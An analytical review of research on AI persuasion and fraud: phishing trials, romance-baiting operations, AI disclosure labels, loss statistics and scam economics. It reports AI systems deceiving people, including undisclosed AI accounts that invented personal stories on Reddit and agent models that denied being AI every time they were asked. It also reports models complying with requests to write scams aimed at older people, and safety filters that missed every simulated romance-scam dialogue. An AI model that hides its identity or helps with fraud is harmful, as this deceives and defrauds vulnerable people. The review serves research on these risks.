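OpenAI tested its models against arguments from r/ChangeMyView without posting there. According to Linch, the models wrote arguments like those on the forum, and contractors rated them against human ones. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile, compared with roughly the 98th for the undisclosed AI accounts that posted on the forum. Linch takes the gap as evidence that typical experiments understate how persuasive models can be.

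The two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's contractors rated single arguments, whereas the Zurich researchers ranked people by their success over many comments. People's averages differ much less than individual comments do, because each person's good and bad comments partly cancel out. A modest advantage on each comment can therefore put a writer near the top when people are ranked by their averages.

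Suppose, for example, that the quality of arguments follows a bell curve, and that differences between people account for one-seventh of the variance. An argument at the 78th percentile is 0.77 standard deviations better than the average argument. Someone whose arguments were typically that good would be 0.77 / √(1/7) = 2.04 standard deviations above the average person, which is the 98th percentile. The one-seventh is invented, but the example shows that GPT-4o could get both scores while being equally persuasive in both tests.

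The live accounts also had the advantage of being able to invent personal experience and choose from 16 drafts. OpenAI's test recorded raters' impressions of the arguments, not whether the arguments changed their minds.

### Does it help to know that it's an AI?

The forum's users thought they were reading comments from people. Governments increasingly want AI systems to identify themselves, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. But the evidence suggests that knowing this does little by itself to protect people from persuasion.

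In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about a policy, such as importing drugs or paying college athletes. The message was labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (interval from 2.9 smaller to 0.8 larger). Older people may be an exception, as they reacted worse to the AI label.

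Earlier studies had often found a different kind of penalty for AI authorship. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. People can give an argument a lower rating and still be persuaded by it.

An AI label may fail to make a chatbot less persuasive because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

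A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. This group shifted by only 6.3 points. The researchers can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered, and they had chosen issues on which people were fairly easy to persuade. Disclosure could protect people more outside the study, where they could leave as soon as they read the warning, while participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

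Vaguer warnings are less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a model that researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. A warning that a chatbot "may" flatter its users is easier to dismiss than a copy of its instructions. People may also find it harder to resist a persuader who tells them what they hope to hear, which is how a romance scam usually begins.

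Knowing that they are talking to an AI could even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so trying to change it seems pointless.

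In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, people who thought the model was human were no harder to persuade than those who didn't. The difference in topic might explain the conflicting results. Few people care enough about exercise times to argue with a machine, but someone defending a belief that matters to them may argue with a machine as readily as with a person. No one has tested this directly.

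On Reddit, an honest label would have exposed the writer's identity as false, an effect that none of these experiments measured. The case for importing drugs is equally strong whoever makes it, but a story of childhood abuse is worthless as testimony if a language model invented it. Labels might therefore protect people better against a false persona than against a policy argument. Fraudsters won't label their own messages, so any warning would have to come from someone else, such as the platform or the victim's bank. The British experiment suggests that the warning should state what the other party wants, and that even then it may remove only about half of the effect.

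## Phishing and romance scams tested against human operators

Participants in the experiments described so far risked at most a small bonus, and nobody tried to defraud them. Other researchers have come closer to real fraud. Some sent fake phishing emails to volunteers or employees, and one group had a language model befriend people for a week under a false identity. They couldn't ethically take anyone's money, so each study covers only part of a fraud, such as researching the target, getting a first response or building trust.

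### The 2024 phishing trial

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people who were recruited around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random, and the researchers recorded who clicked the link. For the automated emails, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email.

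| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts, the same for everyone in the group | 54% |
| Written by AI for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI for each person, with a human making corrections | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI performed on par with human experts. A journal published the trial in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same click rates. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates for the AI and the experts could differ by as much as 28 percentage points in either direction.

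The comparison was also uneven because the experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project, while the AI tailored its emails to each person's work. The trial therefore shows that a mass email written by humans did about as well as emails the AI wrote for each recipient. The experts might have done better if they had researched each target too.

The time savings are clearer. When the researchers did the AI tool's work by hand for four people, they took about 34 minutes per person. The tool did it for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%, though participants had made the search easier by giving their university and field when they signed up. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences, but this figure comes from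 an economic model, and the trial didn't measure profits.

### Older adults

A year later, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, reported a trial with 108 older volunteers from two Californian groups, a seniors' community and a computer club. Reuters journalists worked with the researchers, and one helped recruit and interview the participants. The volunteers had agreed to join a study about emails, and each received one to three phishing emails written by AI models from five companies. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link.

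Since the researchers sent 268 emails, the rate per email was only 4.5%. This isn't directly comparable with the 54% in the earlier trial, because the audience was different and the emails came from shared templates, without research on each person. The trial also included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether a human fraudster would have done better or worse.

The researchers separately tested the safeguards of six models with 240 requests for scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with one or more types of request at least 70% of the time. A fraudster needs only one model that complies, so the strictest developers' safeguards don't protect people much unless the others have similar ones.

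### A larger trial that the human won

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI spear phishing. It covered 7,741 employees of a German university and was presented that August at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. About half of the employees had public information online that the researchers could link to their email address. Most of these people received a personalised email written by a language model, and 100, chosen at random, received one written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing.

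| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the models' personalised emails, which is the share of emails sent. The other rates are shares of emails delivered.)

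The human's click rate was more than twice the models', even though the human had only five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. With 99 emails, the 95% interval for the human's rate is about 17% to 34%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But one person wrote all 99, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

The models were also fairly weak. The researchers assumed an attacker would avoid commercial services to keep the operation secret, so they ran open models on their own computers. The trial is good evidence that a skilled person can beat a cheap, private system. It doesn't show how that person would do against the most capable models of 2026, and neither does the 2024 trial, because its experts didn't write to people individually.

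The models' emails cost much less per click than the human's. The human spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on the 100 emails, which at a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour would cost about $233, or almost $10 for each of the 24 clicks. The researchers put the cost of the models' emails at $150, or about 45 cents per click. A fraudster with thousands of possible targets would do better with the models, even though their emails were less persuasive, but might prefer a human for a few rich targets.

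In a study by Czybik and colleagues, personalisation by the models almost doubled the click rate among people who had public information about them. About 6% of the 600 people in this group who were sent generic emails clicked. The researchers say personalisation almost tripled the rate, but this overstates its effect because most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who couldn't have received a personalised one.

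More information about a target also didn't raise the click rate, which was 12.7% among people with the shortest profiles and about 6% among those with the longest. People with a large public presence may be more wary of strangers' emails. The models may also have made poor use of long profiles, since emails based on them reused slightly less of the profile's wording.

### Why a click is not a loss

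A click only opens a web page. Before any money is lost, the victim usually also has to enter a password or payment details, the fraudster has to use them before anyone notices, and the bank has to let the payment through. In a hypothetical case where 10% of recipients click, a fifth of those enter their details, and a tenth of the attempted thefts succeed, 1,000 emails would produce 100 clicks, 20 sets of details and two thefts.

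In all three trials, people who clicked landed on a survey or an explanation of the study, so none of them could become suspicious and stop. Human and AI writers might also have ranked differently if the trials had counted thefts instead of clicks. An intriguing email could get more clicks than one that looked like a routine request but collect fewer passwords, because many of the people who clicked were only curious.

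An 85-year-old retired physician who had clicked a link in the trial with older adults told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam. The scammer had persuaded him, but his bank declined the transaction.

Phishing emails also have to get past spam filters. The German university trial didn't test this, because the researchers put their own server on the filter's list of approved senders. Language models can also help detect phishing. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But there were only 18 legitimate emails, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 15%, which few people would accept in a spam filter.

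### Inside romance-baiting operations

A romance-baiting scam requires much more conversation than a phishing email. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Most of the workers were human trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to run the scams. Another 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

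The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. In the "line", they build a friendship or romance over weeks or months. In the "sinker", senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest through a fake trading platform. The platform shows invented profits and may pay out small sums early on so that the victim invests more.

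Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of scam labour consists of routine conversation that a language model could take over. The figure comes from one division in Myanmar, where roughly 260 of about 300 staff worked on the hook and line stages. These workers follow detailed playbooks, and one survivor described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues. The researchers confirmed the staffing figures with the division's personnel department, but one division can't represent a whole industry.

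The 87% also counts people and doesn't measure how difficult or valuable their work is. The other 13% get the money from victims, launder it, and run the technology and the organisation. The operation would still need them if a model replaced all 260 conversational workers. Insiders consistently said the final stage was too important to automate, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to hold several conversations at once. None of the insiders reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That may no longer be true if model prices have fallen enough.

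### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. At the end of the week, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app.

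The agent kept up a false identity for much longer than the accounts on Reddit had to. It sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, but people accepted its excuses. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which. They may have recognised the signs only in hindsight, since nearly all of those who had been suspicious during the week had dismissed their suspicions.

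Participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007), most clearly in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher for reliability, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and some described it as an unusually good listener. Attention may be one of its advantages over a scammer handling dozens of conversations at once.

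The AI persuaded 10 of the 22 participants (46%) to install its app, and the human persuaded 4 (18%). Because every participant dealt with both partners, the strength of the result depends on how many complied with only one of them. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, the difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.03). If even one of them complied only with the human, chance is a more plausible explanation (p = 0.07 or higher). The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, which some people may simply have found more useful.

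The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They lacked the experience of real scammers and the fear of punishment that drives trafficked workers, so Gressel and colleagues expect a real operation to do better. The participants weren't typical victims either. Most had degrees, and the researchers suggest that people less experienced with technology could be easier to deceive.

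Participants were asked only to install a free app, which they could later delete. The request resembled a step in the real scam, in which victims often install a fake investment app, but the study didn't test whether participants would put money into the app, add more after a supposed gain, or keep paying when they couldn't withdraw it. Participants also had to talk to both partners every day, so the study couldn't test whether the AI would get a stranger to reply. The study lasted a week, while real scams often last for months, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out during that week, though for reasons unrelated to the study.

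Safeguards did little to prevent the deception. The researchers had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the agent and repeatedly asked if they were AI, which the models denied every time. Three commercial content filters also failed to correctly flag any of 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues, although one, Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of simulated tax scams. Tax scams contain threats and demands, whereas the first weeks of a romance scam look like an ordinary friendship. Someone checking individual messages would find little to object to until the conversation turned to money, and by then a human may have taken over.

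### Learning about the target

A fraudster also has to find out who has money and what might persuade them to part with it. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, compared an AI agent with professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers. Using only sources that anyone can search online, the agent did as well as the investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read the agent's report about themselves rated it highly accurate and estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce it. In some cases, the agent found a home address or evidence of an affair.

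The German trial suggests that knowing more about a person doesn't automatically make an email to them more persuasive. That information may be more useful for choosing victims. In Herley's model, fraud is unprofitable when too few of the people a fraudster attacks are worth attacking. An agent that could cheaply identify people with savings would raise the proportion worth attacking before anyone sent a message. Detailed knowledge of someone's family would also help a fraudster impersonate a relative, but neither phishing trial with personalised emails tested this.

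Other useful facts come out only in conversation, such as whether someone is lonely or has begun to doubt the story. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a related skill with a game in which 35 models tried to guess what a person was hiding, over 5,060 conversations. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together the programme that included this game, which covers dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. If the institute divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 145, enough to separate good guessers from poor ones but not to rank models with similar scores.

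A guessing game may be harder than fraud in one respect, because the person is trying to keep a secret. Romance scam victims often reveal their job, family situation and daily routine to someone they believe is a friend. But a fraudster also has to act on what they learn without alarming the victim, which a guessing game doesn't require. The institute has also studied deception, and Gausen (2025) reported in a talk on its research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, that AI systems beat humans at it. This fits the paid quiz, where Claude had its largest advantage when arguing for wrong answers.

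### Scam phone calls

Many frauds take place by phone, where a caller can press someone to decide at once. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) describes ViKing, a system that combines a language model with synthetic speech and can hold a scam call without human help. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) The researchers gave participants fictitious information, some public and some sensitive, and had the system call them. Participants didn't know that the caller was automated or the purpose of the call. Each successive group received a stronger warning about revealing sensitive information to strangers.

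*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in phone scams, reports that the AI agent ViKing obtained sensitive information at "substantial rates". The test shows that an AI agent can carry out a scam call, but the data were invented, so participants had little reason to protect them. Participants also expected a call as part of a study, whereas a real scammer first has to get someone to answer and stay on the line. Because ViKing made all the calls, the experiment can't show whether a human caller would have obtained more.

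### Which stages have been compared with humans

The table shows which stages of a fraud these studies tested with both AI and people. The donation experiment with professional fundraisers is the closest test of asking for money, although the appeal was honest.

| Stage | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Professional investigators | AI matched them at an eighteenth of the cost (Paleka and colleagues) |
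| Getting a click | Experts who wrote one shared email | Tie, in groups of about 25 (Heiding and colleagues) |
| Getting a click | An expert who wrote to each person | Human ahead, against open models (Czybik and colleagues) |
| Building trust over a week | University staff with brief training | AI ahead (Gressel and colleagues) |
| Getting someone to install a free app | University staff with brief training | AI ahead, but with only 22 participants (Gressel and colleagues) |
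| Asking for part of a £1 bonus | Professional fundraisers | AI ahead, for a real charity |
| Getting a victim to pay their own money | None | Untested |
| Moving the money beyond recovery | None | Untested |

None of these studies compared an AI with an experienced scammer, and the AI's clearest lead in conversation was over people with six hours of training. The evidence is therefore strongest for the early, labour-intensive stages, where AI is also much cheaper than most human labour. A criminal group could benefit now by using AI to find and befriend many more people and leaving the request for money to its senior staff, who already take over at that point. Its income might then depend more on how many victims those staff can handle than on how persuasive the AI is.

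## How much money AI has added to fraud

Nobody has measured how much money AI has added to fraud. The published figures are for losses in frauds where someone noticed AI, and they include money the scammer would have taken without it. If a scammer takes $1,000 from a victim with a model's help but would have taken $900 with a human-written script, the loss involving AI is $1,000, but AI has added only $100. If the victim never suspects that a model was involved, the statistics don't record any use of AI.

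The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects complaints from the public for the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. About 22,000 of the complaints were AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

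The table shows the four types of crime with the largest AI-related losses. Dividing losses by complaints gives the averages.

| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | $224,000 | $122,000 |
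| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | $40,000 | $20,000 |

(In business email compromise, a fraudster impersonates or takes over a business contact's account to get a company to wire money.)

The average loss in AI-related complaints was twice that in other complaints, largely because a larger share of the AI-related ones involved investment fraud, where losses are unusually high. Within individual types of crime, the difference varies. In romance fraud, where conversational skill should help most, AI-related losses were smaller on average. These comparisons are weak evidence because victims who mention AI may differ from those who don't, but they give no sign that AI consistently increases the loss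 per victim.

Total losses were already rising quickly before chatbots became common. They went from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and then took three years to double. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may explain much of the earlier rise, so the slower percentage growth since then doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. The FBI has no AI-related figures from before 2025 for comparison.

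### From $893 million to $68 billion

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) puts Americans' losses to scams in 2025 at about $68 billion, more than three times the FBI's total for all internet crime. The polling company surveyed 5,173 adults, chosen to represent the whole population, and asked whether anyone had deceived them into losing money. It then multiplied three numbers:

5.8% of adults scammed × 267 million adults × $4,371 average loss ≈ $68 billion

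The survey includes people who never complained to the government. Victims reported only 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or federal law enforcement, and only 3% of those that cost them less than $125.

The $68 billion estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from $33 billion to $114 billion, because the average depends heavily on a few large losses. Half of the scams cost $500 or less. Only about 300 people in the sample had lost money personally, so one report of a $200,000 loss would raise the average by about $670 and the national estimate by roughly $10 billion.

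The two totals also cover different things. The FBI's includes losses by companies, as well as crimes such as ransomware and data theft, which don't always involve deception. Gallup counted only individuals who had been deceived, and asked only about the most expensive scam in each household.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives an even larger estimate of $148.2 billion. That total includes $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group scales up the FBI's data, so its estimate is not independent evidence. Its previous edition assumed that victims report about 14% of scams, according to Newser's *Americans May Be Losing $119B a Year to Scams*. Dividing the FBI's $893 million by 14% gives roughly $6.4 billion. This method assumes that unreported scams are as costly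 as reported ones, but Gallup found that victims report small losses much less often, so the result is probably too high.

### Why victims often can't tell

In Gallup's survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake (a synthetic image, video or voice of a real person), according to the victim or someone in their household. If those scams took as much money on average as the others, they account for about $8 billion of the $68 billion in losses. Using the FBI's figure for AI's share of losses instead gives about $3 billion. Both estimates depend on victims' ability to recognise AI.

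Victims have little evidence for judging whether a scammer used AI. A written message carries no reliable sign of who wrote it, and victims don't see much of the help a model gives. The workers in romance-baiting operations said they used ChatGPT to translate and polish their messages, so a victim could spend months talking to a person whose every sentence came from a model. In 40% of the scams in Gallup's survey, a website collected personal or financial information, and a shopper can't see whether a model wrote the site's text or code. Deepfakes may be easier to notice because people have learned to look for odd lip movements. That would skew the 12% towards fake video and away from ordinary conversation.

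Human fraud can also be mistaken for AI fraud. In the paid quiz, half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, so a complaint about a fake fund that promises profits from an AI trading program could count even if people wrote all of the fund's messages.

AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in investment losses overall. The FBI argues that this gap shows many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would look the same if most of these scams used no AI. Finding out how many did use it would require the scammers' own records, such as the chat logs and software accounts that police seize in raids.

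### Do AI tools make crypto scams more profitable?

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, looked at what scammers bought instead of relying on victims. It checked whether scammers it had already identified had paid sellers of AI tools in cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. Operations that had made such payments took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those that had not, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

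The comparison doesn't show that the tools caused the difference, because larger operations have more money to spend on everything, including AI tools. Suppose 10 large operations take in $5 million each and 90 small ones take in $500,000 each, and AI tools don't change what any of them takes in. If 8 of the large operations and 8 of the small ones buy the tools, the buyers average $2.75 million and the others $607,000, which is also a ratio of 4.5.

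The operations without a visible link may also use AI. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays by credit card, leaves no trace of it on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency payments. This would tend to hide a real effect of AI. The tools also include face-swapping software, so the figures cover much more than conversation by language models.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that operations linked to AI received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. It concludes that the same kind of operation is reaching more people and persuading a larger share of them. The figures show only that the operations linked to AI received more transfers, because Chainalysis doesn't know how many people each operation contacted without success. Tom's Hardware gives daily takings of $4,838 and $518, which works out at $138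 per transfer with a link to AI and $133 without. If these averages are comparable, the operations linked to AI received many more payments, but the average payment was hardly any larger.

A better test would compare the same operations before and after they bought AI tools, alongside similar operations that didn't buy any. Chainalysis could attempt this because it has the payment dates. Even then, an operation might buy AI tools while it was expanding for other reasons.

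### The Arup video call

The best-known theft by deepfake took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from its chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million), to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

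The fraud would probably have failed without AI, since the employee doubted the message until the call. AI's role was to forge faces and voices. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings, so the fakes could give instructions but not answer difficult questions. The employee only had to believe that the order was real, not that paying was a good idea, so the fraud didn't depend on the skill measured in experiments where models argue better than debaters.

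The Arup loss was so large mainly because the fraudsters chose an employee who could move millions of dollars on a superior's instructions. Such an employee is a valuable target for any impersonator, and most impersonators still seem to manage without deepfakes. In the FBI's figures for 2025, business email compromise cost $3.05 billion, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of that. Calling the chief financial officer back on a known number would have stopped the Arup fraud, however good the video was.

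### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) sets out the steps from Binance's initial report:

- In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
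- In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed for a post at a company that didn't exist and met its supposed chief executive by video. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
- On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

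The hackers' plan depended on deception, but there is no public evidence that they used AI for it. Binance didn't mention AI in its account of the interview. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, pointed out that experts had warned for years about North Korean hackers and fake job interviews. The interview got one person to run a program rather than hand over money, and the hackers then needed more than a month of technical work to reach the wallets.

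The AI tool belonged to Binance, and the hackers used it to gain access to computers, not to persuade anyone. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more blame on the technology. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he said, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Both views can be right, because AI can make hacking easier without making hackers more persuasive.

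This one theft was seven times as large as all the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. If the FBI received a complaint about it and labeled it AI-related because of the internal tool, the reported total would rise sharply, even though the theft provides almost no evidence about AI persuasion.

### Who is worth a scammer's time

The clearest reason to expect AI to increase fraud is that it makes it cheap to talk to victims. Investment and romance scams used to need trained staff who could talk to each victim for weeks in the right language, and The Next Web says this limited how many people a criminal network could target at once. According to Herley, the cost of these conversations is also why scammers use an absurd story to filter for gullible targets.

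For a single target, his condition for a profitable attack amounts to:

chance of payment × amount paid > cost of the conversation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people reply to a scammer's first message and each person who pays sends $2,000. A conversation costs $100 if a human worker holds it and $1 if a model does, and both are equally persuasive. The scammer breaks even if 5% of targets pay when using human workers, or 0.05% when using a model. The last column adds $5 per person for costs that a model doesn't reduce.

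| Group (invented numbers) | People | Chance of payment | Expected payment per person | Profit per person, human ($100) | Profit per person, model ($1) | Profit per person, model plus $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very gullible | 100 | 20% | $400 | $300 | $399 | $394 |
| Somewhat gullible | 900 | 2% | $40 | −$60 | $39 | $34 |
| Sceptical | 9,000 | 0.2% | $4 | −$96 | $3 | −$2 |

With human workers, the scammer makes the most by talking only to the 100 very gullible people, for a profit of $30,000. But they are hard to find, and talking to all 10,000 people would cost $1 million and bring in $112,000. An absurd story helps by making the other 9,900 give up. With the model, talking to everyone costs $10,000, and the profit is $102,000. The number of victims rises from 20 to 56, and the 36 new ones are people the scammer would previously have ignored.

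In this example, cutting the cost of conversation a hundredfold multiplies profit by only 3.4, because the people who become worth pursuing seldom pay. The real multiple depends on how many people are slightly too sceptical to be worth a human fraudster's time, and nobody knows that number.

Being more persuasive also adds more profit when conversations are cheap. Doubling everyone's chance of paying would add $40,000 to the scammer's profit with human workers, who would still talk only to the very gullible. With the model, it would add $112,000, because the scammer is already talking to everyone.

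By making conversations cheaper, AI should also make it worthwhile for scammers to pursue smaller sums, which would lower the average loss. The FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud show some sign of this. Complaints rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. But Chainalysis found the opposite for cryptocurrency scams in general, with the average payment rising from $782 to $2,764, according to Investment Executive. Both could be right, because the FBI counts complaints and Chainalysis counts payments, but neither change can be attributed to AI.

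### Costs that stay high

The $5 in the last column is the cost of reaching people, such as buying advertisements and phone numbers and replacing accounts that platforms close. It is small compared with the human worker's $100 but five times the model's $1. With it included, using the model cuts the total cost per person from $105 to $6, about eighteenfold instead of a hundredfold. The 9,000 sceptics are then no longer worth pursuing, and the scammer's profit with the model is $70,000. People's attention is also scarce, since 41% of Americans told Gallup that they get at least one scam attempt a day. If every scammer uses a model, they will all be competing for the same people's replies and savings.

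Moving the money is a separate expense. A model can persuade someone to pay, but the scammer still needs an account to receive the payment and a way to pass it on before a bank or exchange freezes it. Criminals pay specialists for this. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. If launderers and freezes take 40% of each payment, an expected payment of $40 is worth $24 to the scammer, however little the conversation cost. The Binance hackers had months to prepare, but the exchange's response still froze about $2.85 billion.

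The risk of arrest may even grow as conversations get cheaper, because more people who don't pay can report the account, save the messages or warn others. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 people the human scammer talks to don't pay, compared with 9,944 of the model's 10,000. Police can also contact victims before they have lost everything. The FBI says its Operation Level Up, which does this for cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. A scammer who works from a country where the police are corrupt or indifferent has less to fear from arrest, but can still lose accounts and money.

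How much a scammer saves also depends on whom the model replaces. A romance-baiting group that relies on trafficked workers has a small wage bill to cut. A scammer in a rich country who had to pay ordinary wages would save more. A scammer who works alone would also gain more, because one person could not hold thousands of conversations without the model.

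## Getting people to sign, join and work for a cause

Unlike a fraud, which is over once the money has moved, recruitment usually proceeds through growing requests. Someone signs a petition, stays in contact, joins, gives up evenings to the work, and may eventually take a risk for the group. There is good experimental evidence on signing, some on staying in contact, and very little on the later steps.

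### Signing a real petition

The best evidence on signing comes from two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with a total of 14,779 British participants. Software assigned each person a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the welfare of pigs. A model then talked to them for about seven minutes on average, with instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. Anyone who agreed went to a separate website to sign, and had to accept email updates from the organisation behind the petition. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

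Signing rose by 19.7 points in the second experiment, or about one extra signature for every five conversations, compared with 12.8 points in the first. The second experiment used newer models and instructions designed to produce action. Those instructions don't explain the whole increase, because an instruction used in both experiments, to give facts about the issue, also became more effective, with its effect rising from about 12 points to 16.2.

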